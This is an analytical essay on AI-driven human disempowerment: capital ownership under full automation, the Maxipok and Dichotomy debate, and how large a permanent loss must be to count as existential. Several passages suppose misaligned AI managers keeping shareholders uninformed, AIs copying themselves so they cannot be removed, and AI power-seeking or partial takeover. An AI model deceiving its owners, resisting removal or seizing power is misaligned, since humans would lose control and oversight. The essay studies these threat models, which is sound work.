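Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why ownership would matter much more than it does now. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so adding capital has historically made capital less profitable and labour better paid. This has kept capital's share of income in developed countries between about 20% and 40%. If robots could do every job, capital would no longer need workers, and its share would rise towards 100%. Restrepo (2025), in a chapter on the economics of artificial general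 intelligence, likewise finds that labour's share of GDP converges to zero, while wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work.

Trammell and Patel expect nearly everything to end up with the descendants of today's wealthy, particularly those who save the most. The US Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and apparently well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014, and they think full automation could bring an income Gini of about 0.95. These figures describe inequality between humans, but the same logic would apply to an AI system that was allowed to own property, since it might save more patiently than any human family.

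Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a simpler version of the argument, in which everyone will have access to roughly equally good AI investment advisers and will therefore earn the same return, so today's fortunes will all grow at the same rate. This applies the strategy-stealing assumption to investment, and it implies that humans will keep a fixed share of wealth as long as they reinvest as much as everybody else.

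The best-known reply is Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which compares humanity to the landed aristocracy. Aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power. Within one or two centuries they had become minor players, peacefully in many countries. Land stopped being the most valuable kind of capital, and most of the growth went to new firms that outsiders found hard to invest in. Some of those firms needed little outside money because they could fund their expansion from profits.

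Millidge argues that owners would have to capture all of the new value to keep their position. If the original owners lost 1% of their share to AI systems in each round of growth, they would have half of the economy after 69 rounds and 1% after 459. He thinks incumbents in real economies probably capture less than half of new value. If the owners lost half of their share in each round, they would have less than 1% after seven rounds.

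This calculation assumes that nothing flows back. Suppose humans lose a fraction $\ell$ of their share to AI systems in each round, and taxes return a fraction $\tau$ of the AI systems' share. Humanity's share $h$ settles where the two flows are equal:

$$\ell h = \tau(1-h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = \frac{\tau}{\ell + \tau}.$$

With a leak of 1%, humans end up with half if the tax is 1% and with 80% if it is 4%. They end up with nothing only if the tax is zero, so a leak need not turn a partial loss into a total one if humans can keep collecting the tax.

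Davidson thinks people could easily tax AI wages at more than 50%, and that the wages might be small anyway. Because people can make more AI workers cheaply, competition could push wages down to the cost of the computers the AIs run on, leaving the AIs nothing to save. A commenter replies that, by the same reasoning, companies would never grow. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and become very hard to dislodge.

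Much of this disagreement is about whether AI systems will own anything. Trammell and Patel point out that new entrepreneurs stop displacing old fortunes once the entrepreneurs are themselves capital owned by humans. Millidge's leak occurs only if AI systems keep what they earn. He agrees that people have little direct economic incentive to build these systems, since a system that follows its owner's wishes is more useful to the owner. He expects such systems to come from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy. People might also create them on purpose. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, proposes a kind of corporation run by AI and accepts that successful ones would accumulate resources. Its remedy is taxation, together with humans' continued ability to vote and regulate.

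Kulveit points out, in reply to Davidson, that taxes, votes and property rights all depend on a state that continues to act for its citizens. Davidson answers that people's incomes already depend on the state. Another reply is that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might. Once people live entirely on what they own, rather than on wages, a single change in the law could take everything.

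In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit (2026) complains that economists change a few numbers and assume that society otherwise works much as before. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology writer Ben Thompson has a related doubt about Trammell and Patel's essay, finding it contradictory to imagine that AI could become so dominant while property law stayed so stable.

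Even secure ownership may not give humans much power. Millidge notes that shareholders already have limited control over managers, who know more about the business and care more about each decision. If AI managers thought faster and understood far more, humans could own every share and have little idea what their companies were doing. He suspects that the practical point of no return might come long before humans lost their majority of the capital. This may be his strongest point, because it applies even if AI systems own nothing. The AI managers would have to be at least somewhat misaligned, though, since managers who truthfully explained the options and followed the owners' wishes would leave the owners in control.

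None of these outcomes has to make people poorer. Millidge expects most people to live much better than they do now, even as their share of the economy falls. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, suggests that a gradual, peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He compares it to the decline of the aristocracy, which he says hardly anyone now regrets.

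### What the current numbers measure

Labour's share of income is the most readily available statistic on humanity's loss of power. But as long as humans own the capital, a fall in that share only moves income from workers to shareholders and does not itself reduce humanity's total income.

It is also unclear how much AI has changed labour's share so far. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) notes that much of the measured rise in capital's share in earlier decades came from housing and firms' higher markups, and that evidence is mixed on whether AI is visibly displacing labour across the economy.

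A falling labour share might still be an early warning. Kulveit argues that people's influence depends on the economy needing them, so the need should decline before the influence does. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models one part of that need, which is that workers' savings currently help pay for investment in automation. The paper defines "breakaway" as the point at which income from capital and artificial labour generates enough saving to keep automation advancing without workers' savings.

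To measure power more directly, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. Even these measures could mislead, because they don't distinguish power that people have delegated from power they have lost.

Whether a partial loss grows into a total one depends most on the difference in growth rates between AI systems that cooperate with humans and those that don't, and nobody has a good estimate of that difference. The researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that uncooperative systems will probably spread faster. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* treats this as an open question, with a central estimate of no difference and a wide range in both directions.

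## Whether the future is worth nearly everything or nearly nothing

If humanity permanently kept half the power, Xu would count that as keeping half the future's value. On the all-or-nothing view, a partial loss matters only if it changes the chance of a superb future rather than a nearly worthless one.

### *Astronomical Waste* and Maxipok

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) starts by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. It contains about $10^{13}$ stars. He takes an estimate that advanced technology could get $10^{42}$ computer operations a second out of each star, while a human brain performs about $10^{17}$. The supercluster could therefore support $10^{38}$ simulated minds at once, so every century of delay loses about $10^{38}$ potential lives. Even if all the people are biological,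 with ten billion around each star, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost every second.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner, even though those numbers seem to favor hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions now are unlikely to change the date of settlement by more than decades. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. For standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should therefore be "priority number one, two, three and four". The argument also works for many people who aren't utilitarians, provided they think the value of a good life doesn't depend much on when it is lived or how many other people there are.

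Bostrom later turned this conclusion into a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome". An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Maxipok has an odd consequence for partial losses, because under it all OK outcomes count the same. Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction and can reduce it to 9% by permanently giving half its power to an AI system that will waste it. If losing half isn't an existential catastrophe, following Maxipok means taking the deal. On the proportional view, the deal lowers the expected value of the future from 0.9 to about 0.46.

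*Astronomical Waste* doesn't justify that deal, because it compares risk only with delay, not with a permanently worse future. By the same arithmetic, losing half the supercluster for a billion years is as bad as a delay of 500 million years. The size of the future makes partial losses enormous too, so ignoring them, as Maxipok recommends, requires some further reason.

### Beckstead's objection and Bostrom's reply

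The philosopher Nick Beckstead noticed this gap in 2013. He used "trajectory change" to mean any lasting change in how the world develops. Preventing extinction is an extreme example, and the QWERTY keyboard is a much smaller one. It suited early typewriters and people learned it, so switching now would be a nuisance. Beckstead was interested in changes that might last far longer, especially changes in values. Future people can usually fix the problems we leave them, but they may not recognize something as a problem if their values have changed.

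Beckstead agreed with Bostrom that the long-run future matters most, but denied that this makes existential risk the best thing to work on. Preventing extinction is obviously better than improving the future by a millionth, but the smaller improvement might be much easier to achieve.

Bostrom replied that many trajectory changes already count as existential catastrophes, since the term covers getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state. He also complained that you can make any principle safer by weakening it, until it amounts to "do what is best". But he conceded, in a passage that *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, that the concept of existential risk is most useful if plausible futures split fairly cleanly into superb and terrible ones, and less useful if they vary continuously in how good they are.

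### What Dichotomy claims

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi call the assumption behind Maxipok "Dichotomy". According to Dichotomy, the difference that human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe has a distribution over possible futures that is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". One cluster of futures has low or near-zero value, and another has very high value. Few futures lie between the clusters, and nothing we do can move an outcome outside them.

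Maxipok follows if we add two fairly modest assumptions: that we can meaningfully change the total probability of the bad cluster, and that differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between clusters. For example, suppose bad futures are worth between 0 and 0.01 and good ones between 0.99 and 1. Turning every future into the best one in its cluster would add at most 0.01 to the expected value. Moving a single percentage point of probability from the bad cluster to the good one would add about the same.

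MacAskill and Assadi therefore restate Maxipok as the claim that, in the decisions with the highest long-term stakes, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in what it achieves by reducing existential risk. They suggest 90% of the maximum for "near-best" and 88% for "close to near-best".

If Dichotomy is true, humanity could still lose half its power, but a lasting loss of half the future's value would be rare. A loss of power that cuts the probability of a good future from 80% to 60% lowers expected value by about 0.2, where a good future is worth about 1. One that leaves the probability unchanged lowers expected value by almost nothing. The only thing worth worrying about would then be the chance of losing nearly everything.

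### Why civilisations might converge

Extinction fits Dichotomy well, but it's less obvious why civilisations that survive should end up near the best possible outcome. In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom mentions the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best track over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value is good enough to achieve 90% of it. They compare this to an object passing a planet, which either escapes the planet's gravity or falls in.

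This is more plausible than it first sounds, because there is so much time. Suppose a civilisation starts at 1% of the possible value and removes 1% of its remaining shortfall every century. After $t$ centuries its value is

$$v(t) = 1 - 0.99 \times 0.99^{t}.$$

It reaches 10% after about a thousand years, 64% after ten thousand, and 90% after about 23,000. A civilisation that lasted a billion years would spend nearly all of its history close to the best. The main danger would be lock-in, because the same civilisation would stay at about 10% if it permanently fixed its institutions after its first thousand years.

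AI might speed the process up. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill note that much moral disagreement may really be about facts, or may come from mistakes that people would admit once they were pointed out. Advanced AI could help with both. It could also let each person run billions of simulations of what they would think after millions of years of reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of their early readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was truly valuable and bringing it about.

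If AI systems would also converge on the same values, it would matter little who held power, and even losing all power to AI might leave the future close to the best possible. So the convergence argument can make losses of power seem less important and partial losses of value seem rare.

### What people do when they have everything

There is another argument for convergence that doesn't require people to become any more moral than they are now. Suppose someone spends $x$ on themselves and $y$ on moral aims, and their preferences have the form

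$$U = f(x) + g(y).$$

Here $f$ is strictly concave, which means each extra unit spent on yourself adds less than the one before. For example, a second house adds less than the first. The function $g$ is roughly linear, so helping the thousandth person matters about as much as helping the first. Economists call preferences of this form quasilinear.

Suppose $f(x) = \ln x$ and $g(y) = y/1{,}000{,}000$. Someone with these preferences cares very little about morality at ordinary levels of wealth. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds $1/x$, which is more than the one millionth added by a dollar given to moral aims until they have spent a million dollars on themselves. After that, every further dollar goes to moral aims. A person with \$500,000 gives nothing away, a person with \$10 million gives away 90%, and a person with \$1 billion gives away 99.9%. If future people are millions or billions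 of times richer than we are, then even those with a weak moral preference could give nearly everything they own to moral aims. The only exceptions would be people with essentially no such preference, who are supposedly rare.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom had already doubted that people's self-interested wants must eventually be satisfied. He agrees that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But future technology might let people spend resources on greatly expanding their minds or living for billions of subjective years, and it isn't clear that the benefits would level off.

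How today's rich use their money is weak evidence against the argument. By Forethought's figures, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Some may be planning to give more later, and a billionaire is still poor compared with the owner of a galaxy. But if the quasilinear story were right and the turning point came at an ordinary level of comfort, billionaires should already be giving away nearly everything.

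### Dictators, collectors and temples

MacAskill and Assadi first reply to the convergence argument with the case of an immortal dictator who has power over the whole world. Evolutionary pressures wouldn't constrain such a person, so convergence would depend on the dictator discovering what is good and acting on it. But the dictator might discover it and not care. Perhaps nobody can sincerely believe that something is good without feeling some pull towards it, but then a dictator who likes the current arrangement has a reason to avoid learning what is good.

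Some self-interested wants also have no limit. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many galaxies as possible. Someone who wants to be the richest person in the world can satisfy that want, but if many people share it, they will compete for resources forever. The quasilinear argument gives a good reason to expect that most of the universe will be used to satisfy the wants that saturate slowest, but those wants may have nothing to do with morality.

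Even people who spend everything on moral aims could be mistaken about what is good. For example, they might fill their share of space with temples to their god. We can't infer much from present agreement on things like health and freedom, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Two utilitarians who agree that only happiness matters could disagree about which physical structures produce the most of it, or which experiences are best.

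Moorhouse and MacAskill think it would help somewhat if there were objective moral truths, because people would be more likely to end up with the same beliefs. But the truth might seem so strange or demanding that few people would want to act on it. If there are no such truths, people may find it easier to act on their own conclusions, but they have much less reason to reach the same ones.

A reader responding to MacAskill and Assadi defends a narrower kind of convergence. Some people want to do whatever is best, even if it is something they hadn't thought of. If they all pool their evidence, their moral views should move closer together. This doesn't work for people with fixed causes. If you want to help chickens and I want to help cows, sharing information won't settle our disagreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people are more like the second group, and that many would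 find their own perfectly reflective self alien and unwelcome.

Past moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, may be weaker evidence for convergence than it seems. We judge the past by modern values, so it's unsurprising that modern values look better. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated people organised, protested and went on strike. Chickens can't do that, and people could design digital minds never to complain.

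These replies make it hard to believe that nearly every surviving civilisation ends up near the top, but they don't show that futures are spread evenly between the extremes. If the best outcome is a very narrow target and convergence fails, most surviving civilisations might end up near the bottom. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if we survive, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% because of the arguments about convergence and about trade between people with different values, and later settled on 5–10%. An expected value of 7% could mean that we are certain to get 7%, but it could also mean that the future is still all-or-nothing, with a 7% chance of the best outcome and a 93% chance of nothing.

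"Near the bottom" is also relative to the best possible future. As *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out, a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one could still be far better than the world today.

### Averaging over what we don't know

MacAskill and Assadi argue more generally that nobody knows whether Dichotomy is true, and that this uncertainty tends to give some probability to futures of intermediate value. Suppose you think there's an even chance that Dichotomy is true. If it's true, every future is worth about 0 or about 1. If it's false, suppose all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. You should then give a 40% probability to futures worth between 0.1 and 0.9. Someone 90% confident in Dichotomy would still give them 8%.

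But, as they acknowledge, this argument assumes that the best future is equally good on both theories, which may not be true. Suppose the best future is worth 1,000 units if Dichotomy is true and only 1 unit if it's false. On a common scale, every future on the second theory is then worth at most a thousandth as much as the best future on the first. The gap reappears because all the intermediate futures now fall into the cluster near zero.

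MacAskill and Assadi reject one possible argument for such a difference in stakes. It says that if civilisations don't converge, moral realism (the view that there are objective moral truths) may be false, and that less may be at stake if it is. They reject the first step because people could fail to converge even if realism were true, either by never learning the truth or by learning it and ignoring it.

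A more promising route relies on the idea that the best uses of resources are vastly more efficient than most others. Some ways of comparing theories give more weight to a theory on which the best use is a thousand times as good as typical uses. But the same methods give still more weight to a theory on which it is a hundred thousand times as good, and more again if it is ten billion times as good. Unless your confidence in these theories falls as fast as the stakes rise, each more extreme theory adds more to the average than the last, and the expected value grows without limit. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that such methods give too much weight to theories with extreme upsides. That seems reasonable, but there is no agreed way to compare stakes between moral theories, so the averaging argument makes Dichotomy less likely without refuting it.

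### Futures that vary by degree

On the rival view, the value of the future can fall almost anywhere between the extremes. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents this with a graph of how well things are going at each moment, with time along the bottom. The value of the future is the area under the curve, and the value of changing the future is the area between the old curve and the new one. If the curve has a constant height $v$ and lasts for a time $T$, extinction at the start removes an area of $vT$. A permanent halving of the height removes $vT/2$. Both losses are on the same scale, and there is no point at which a loss becomes different in kind.

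The graph also helps to explain why all-or-nothing thinking is tempting. A comment on Ord's chapter, in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, separates how long civilisation lasts from how good it is. Its length is plausibly close to all-or-nothing, since we may die out within the next thousand years or survive for billions. Its quality could be anywhere from 100% (the best possible) to −100% (the worst possible). Extinction changes the length, while a partial loss of power mostly changes the quality, so people who think carefully about extinction may get used to an all-or-nothing pattern that doesn't apply to partial losses.

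Defenders of Maxipok could still say that changes in the quality of the future, even those caused by dictatorships and world wars, may eventually fade unless they end in extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this view persistence scepticism. Instead of Maxipok, the view supports maximising the chance that some human-originating civilisation survives. A civilisation of AI systems would count as one even if it had killed all the humans. A thorough sceptic would therefore have no long-run reason to care about losing half or even all of our power to AI. MacAskill and Assadi reject the scepticism because they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

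In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt criticizes MacAskill and Assadi for attacking an unusually strong form of Maxipok. He argues that Maxipok is a heuristic, so it can't be true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might adopt. He grants that Bostrom sometimes writes in support of a strong form, but isn't sure that he himself would have accepted MacAskill and Assadi's precise version even when he broadly believed in Maxipok. He also points out that they suggest alternatives without directly arguing that these would do more good in expectation than following Maxipok. A commenter on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short version of the paper, objects that we don't know whether slowing AI development or pressing on with it would reduce existential risk, so a rule to reduce that risk doesn't help much.

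Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker version of Dichotomy more plausible. He suggests that most lock-ins that would predictably move us away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had, and so would themselves be existential catastrophes. That would make Maxipok a good guide in most cases. But he says "most" deliberately, and mentions one exception, a universe split equally between a civilisation that will do good things with its half and one that won't.

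## How large a loss must be to count as existential

Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that a nuclear war that killed 99% of people would be far less bad than extinction because the survivors could recover, and most of civilisation's possible history is still ahead. If that whole history were a single day, only a fraction of a second would have passed. If a share of power is lost permanently, there is no later recovery to consider, so we have to judge the loss by its size.

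How much recovery matters depends on how long civilisation would otherwise last. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of reducing existential risk, notes that recovering from the 99% war would take centuries. *High risk, low reward* also sets out a simple model, due to Ord, in which each century that humanity survives is worth $v$ and the probability of extinction in each century is $r$. The expected value of the future is then

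$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

Suppose the war makes the next three centuries worthless but changes nothing else, while the loss of power halves the value of every century from now on.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected value of the future | Lost if three centuries are worthless | Lost if every century is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 49% | 50% |
| 2% | 49 centuries | 6% | 50% |
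| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 0.3% | 50% |

If extinction is unlikely, the survivors in Parfit's example lose almost nothing in the long run. If the risk of extinction is 20% a century, humanity probably doesn't have long anyway, so three bad centuries are nearly as great a loss as permanently losing half of everything. The permanent loss is 50% whatever the risk of extinction.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him about extinction, but they might disagree with each other about losing half the galaxies. Classical utilitarians care about the sum of happiness, and half the galaxies can hold roughly half the happiness. The other group cares most about the highest achievements in science, art and moral progress. With half the galaxies, humanity could perhaps still reach nearly all of the scientific and artistic achievements, since a great symphony doesn't seem to require the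 other half. But the highest moral progress may be impossible if an unaligned AI runs half the world, because Parfit had in mind a wholly just worldwide community.

### Four kinds of definition

Greaves surveys definitions based on extinction, actual value, expected value and potential. They give different verdicts on a half-loss.

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. Under this definition, even a total loss of power doesn't count if such life survives. Greaves thinks the definition is too narrow. She wants to include, for example, climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. This resembles a partial loss of power, because the future is just as long but contains less.

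The second kind of definition counts an event as existential if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's actual value. This definition is hard to apply because we might not know for centuries whether an event qualified. For example, an AI takeover of half the power would turn out to have been an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to take the rest, but not if humanity won that half back 200 years later.

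This definition may also count too many events. Helping a stranger across the road can change which people are later born, so it could unpredictably lead to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the help itself an existential catastrophe, but she doesn't think this obviously causes any problems.

The third kind uses expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Greaves makes this more exact. Let $V$ be the value of the future and $p$ the probabilities that our evidence supports before the event. Let $p_C$ be the probabilities on the supposition that event $C$ happens, and $p_X$ the probabilities on the supposition that humanity goes immediately and painlessly extinct. Then $C$ is an existential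 catastrophe if

$$E[V,p]-E[V,p_C] > \alpha\,\bigl(E[V,p]-E[V,p_X]\bigr).$$

The left side is the expected value that $C$ destroys. The bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy, and $\alpha$ is a large fraction below 1. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and, before the event, we were certain of a future worth 1. An event that halves the future's value destroys 0.5, so it is an existential catastrophe if 0.5 is greater than $\alpha$.

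On this approach, the danger that a partial loss will grow counts from the start. Suppose an AI system has taken half the power and there is a probability $q$ that it will eventually take the rest. If value is proportional to power, the future is now worth $0.5(1-q)$ in expectation. With $\alpha$ at 90%, the first loss is an existential catastrophe if $q$ is more than 80%. So someone with a very demanding threshold could still disagree with Xu about losing half if they were confident enough that the AI would take the rest.

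Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that if any large enough fall in expected value counts as an existential catastrophe, then learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could be one. Greaves avoids this through the way she calculates $p_C$. If we simply update on the news that $C$ has happened, we attribute to $C$ everything it is evidence of. She prefers counterfactual imaging, in which we consider what would follow if $C$ happened and hold fixed whatever $C$ doesn't cause. Discovering that the universe is small doesn't cause it to be small, so on this method the discovery isn't a catastrophe.

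Bostrom's and Ord's definitions are of the fourth kind, based on the loss of humanity's potential. Greaves's example of a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown shows why potential can't be measured by the best future that is still possible. The best possible future is as good after the takeover as before it, so by this measure potential hasn't fallen. But expected value has fallen by 99%, if an overthrow would restore the full value of the future and the future would be worthless without one.

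In this sense of "potential", an AI takeover would not count as an existential catastrophe either. Carlsmith observes that very good futures remain open to a totalitarian regime or an AI system "if they wanted", just as jumping out of a window is open to him. An AI that had taken all of humanity's power could still decide to give it back, so humanity could lose half or all of its power without losing any potential in this sense.

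Another option is to measure potential by how well we'd expect things to go if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves objects that many catastrophes are catastrophes because we don't expect humanity to follow that policy. She concludes that the most sensible meaning of "potential" is expected value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord reached the same conclusion by considering a similar case, a regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. It seems wrong to deny that entering the regime is an existential catastrophe, but if humanity does escape, it seems odd to say that the loss was permanent. They attribute this problem to treating potential as either present or gone.

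Greaves's preferred definition requires a *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value. She requires permanence to rule out cases such as a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century and then dies, with things back to normal by 2200, even though the suffering might be as bad as extinction. A permanent loss of half of expected value would therefore meet her definition if half counts as a large fraction.

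### Fifty per cent or ninety

Greaves discusses the size of $\alpha$ only in a footnote. She says that any choice is somewhat vague or arbitrary, and that this is desirable because the concept is vague in the same way. She writes that one might take $\alpha$ to be 90%, but "50% would also be reasonable".

Losing half is well below the first threshold and equal to the second. Her inequality requires a loss greater than $\alpha$, so a loss of exactly 50% fails both tests, while a loss of 51% passes the easier one. Nobody can estimate the value of the future to the nearest percentage point, so the definition can't settle whether Xu is right about a loss of half.

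Ord's account is more favourable to Xu. He too leaves the threshold vague, but he reserves the term for cases where "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*). Losing 60% of our potential would meet the first condition but not the second, because 40% is more than "very little". The post suggests rewording Ord's definition to require the loss of the "vast majority" of our potential. It calls smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes", and adds that "non-existential" doesn't mean unimportant.

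The way Greaves introduces the idea also gives some support to a high threshold. She describes an existential catastrophe as roughly any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. Losing half the value is only half as bad as extinction, and we wouldn't normally call that about as bad.

The best reason for a lower threshold is that losing 90% of power doesn't seem to differ in kind from losing 50%. Deaths are different, because a war that kills 90% of people may be much more likely to end civilisation than one that kills 50%. But if value is proportional to power, each percentage point of power lost removes the same amount of value. A 90% threshold then separates a future worth 0.11 from a nearly identical one worth 0.09, and groups the first with a future worth 0.99.

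Perhaps the threshold should depend on what we use the term for. A threshold of 90% is sensible if the term is meant to cover only losses comparable to extinction, but even 50% may be too high if it should cover anything that threatens a large part of the long-run future, since a tenth of that future is still an enormous amount.

Whatever the threshold, the loss is measured against what the future could have been, not against life today. In a passage the post quotes, Ord says that merely locking in the current state of civilisation would be an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds it. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer immediately, though the long-term results may be terrible. So people with half the reachable universe might be far richer than anyone now alive, but that doesn't help Xu's case.

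All of these thresholds use extinction as the benchmark, which assumes that extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves notes that some people reject this assumption, for example because they doubt that it is bad for possible future people never to exist. They would need another benchmark, but they would probably still want a term that covers a permanent world dictatorship, because the people living under it would exist and have bad lives.

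### Half of which baseline

If we define the loss by expected value, its size depends on what we expected before. Suppose there's a 60% chance that the future will have its full value of 1, and otherwise it will be worth nothing. Its expected value is 0.6. Now compare two events:

- The first guarantees a future worth exactly half. Expected value falls from 0.6 to 0.5, a loss of about 17%.
- The second halves the value of the good outcome but leaves the 40% risk where it was. Expected value falls from 0.6 to 0.3, a loss of 50%.

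An AI system could take half the power in either event. This is far from an existential catastrophe on either of Greaves's thresholds if the half is guaranteed, but it is again borderline if the half is not guaranteed.

The second event is probably more realistic. After losing half its computers and weapons to an unaligned AI, humanity would still face pandemics and the next unaligned AI, and might well be more vulnerable to them. If the risk of ending up with nothing rose from 40% to 60%, expected value would fall to 0.2, a 67% loss that passes the 50% threshold but not the 90% one.

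For a guaranteed half, the verdict depends on how optimistic you were. If you thought the chance of full value was $P$, with nothing otherwise, a guaranteed half costs you a fraction

$$1-\frac{0.5}{P}$$

of the expected value. This is 50% if you were certain of success and zero if you thought the chances were even. If you were more pessimistic than that, the guaranteed half is an improvement. Two people could therefore agree completely about what the AI took and what was left, and disagree about whether anything bad had happened overall.

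The baseline also affects how a recovery is classified. Cotton-Barratt and Ord introduce the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that greatly raises expected value, such as the origin of life. Greaves suggests that the increase should be at least comparable to the existing expected value. Suppose humanity's expected value falls from 1 to 0.5 and later unexpectedly returns to 1. The recovery would be an existential eucatastrophe by Greaves's criterion because it doubles the expected value. With a 90% threshold for catastrophes, however, the earlier fall would not be an existential catastrophe, since it removes only half of the original value.

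### Losses that accumulate

A high threshold for single events can also miss a series of smaller losses. Suppose the value of the future is proportional to humanity's power, and humanity loses half of its remaining power four times. Together these losses remove 93.75% of the original value, though no single loss comes close to 90%. Eleven successive losses of 20% of what remains would remove about 91%.

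With a threshold just under 50%, humanity would instead suffer four existential catastrophes, the last of which would destroy only 6.25% of the original value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept results like this. If humanity enters a totalitarian regime with a slight hope of escape and later loses that hope, they count two existential catastrophes, because each removes most of the expected value remaining at the time. If the chance of escape was 1%, the second catastrophe removes only 1% of the original value.

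Greaves considers a definition that would catch a slow decline without lowering the threshold. Under it, an existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier and a later time if expected value falls by a large enough fraction in between. The four halvings together reduce expected value by 93.75%, which exceeds the threshold. This definition uses objective chances instead of probabilities based on evidence, and Greaves leans against it because it's unclear which science should supply the chances. It might be simpler to treat the whole series of halvings as one event, as historians do with the fall of the Roman Empire.

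It would still be hard to say when the catastrophe happened. Ord dates slow disasters such as climate change by their point of no return. But each of the four halvings was irreversible, so there were four such points. The total loss was 87.5% after the third halving and passed 90% only with the fourth, which was the smallest in absolute terms. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could easily happen this way, with no step large enough to cause alarm.

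### What writers on AI risk count

Most writing on AI risk avoids these problems by discussing only total losses. Carlsmith's fourth premise is that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. His fifth is that this power-seeking will scale until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. An AI system that took half of everything would far exceed the damage threshold in the fourth premise but might not satisfy the fifth. Carlsmith later raised his estimate of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 to more than 10%. That estimate therefore excludes the chance that humanity loses half its power and stably keeps the rest.

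Carlsmith briefly considers humans sharing power with misaligned AI systems. An AI might have made so many copies of itself that people couldn't remove them all without shutting down the internet, or it might control weapons that made further fighting too destructive. He thinks the situation would by then be "quite dire", and he wonders how stable it would be, since the AI systems would still have reasons to increase their power.

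His fifth premise also concerns how many people lose power, not how much of it humanity keeps. If an AI took half the power and a few dozen humans held the other half, nearly all humans would be disempowered, but humanity's share would still be 50%. This would satisfy the premise only if "roughly all" allows for a few dozen exceptions.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing "effectively all power" held by civilisations that began on Earth, whether or not humans survive. Under this definition, an AI that seized only half of that power would not have taken over. Greenblatt also excludes outcomes in which digital descendants of humans, such as emulated minds, hold an appreciable fraction of the power.

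The definition also excludes power that AI systems acquire by trading with humans, as long as they largely keep their side of the deals. Greenblatt wouldn't call it a takeover even if people sold 99% of their influence to AI systems over a century of honest transactions.

Surveys are harder to interpret because they often combine several outcomes. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, how likely humanity was to go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the mean was 34.1%, the median 25% and the range 5% to 95%. They had chosen to work on such risks, so their estimates are probably higher than those of AI experts in general.

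If extinction and disempowerment are both worth nothing and every other future has full value, a guarantee of half the full value would lower expected value by a third for someone who gave the median answer. For the nine respondents who answered 70% or more, it would raise expected value by at least two thirds.

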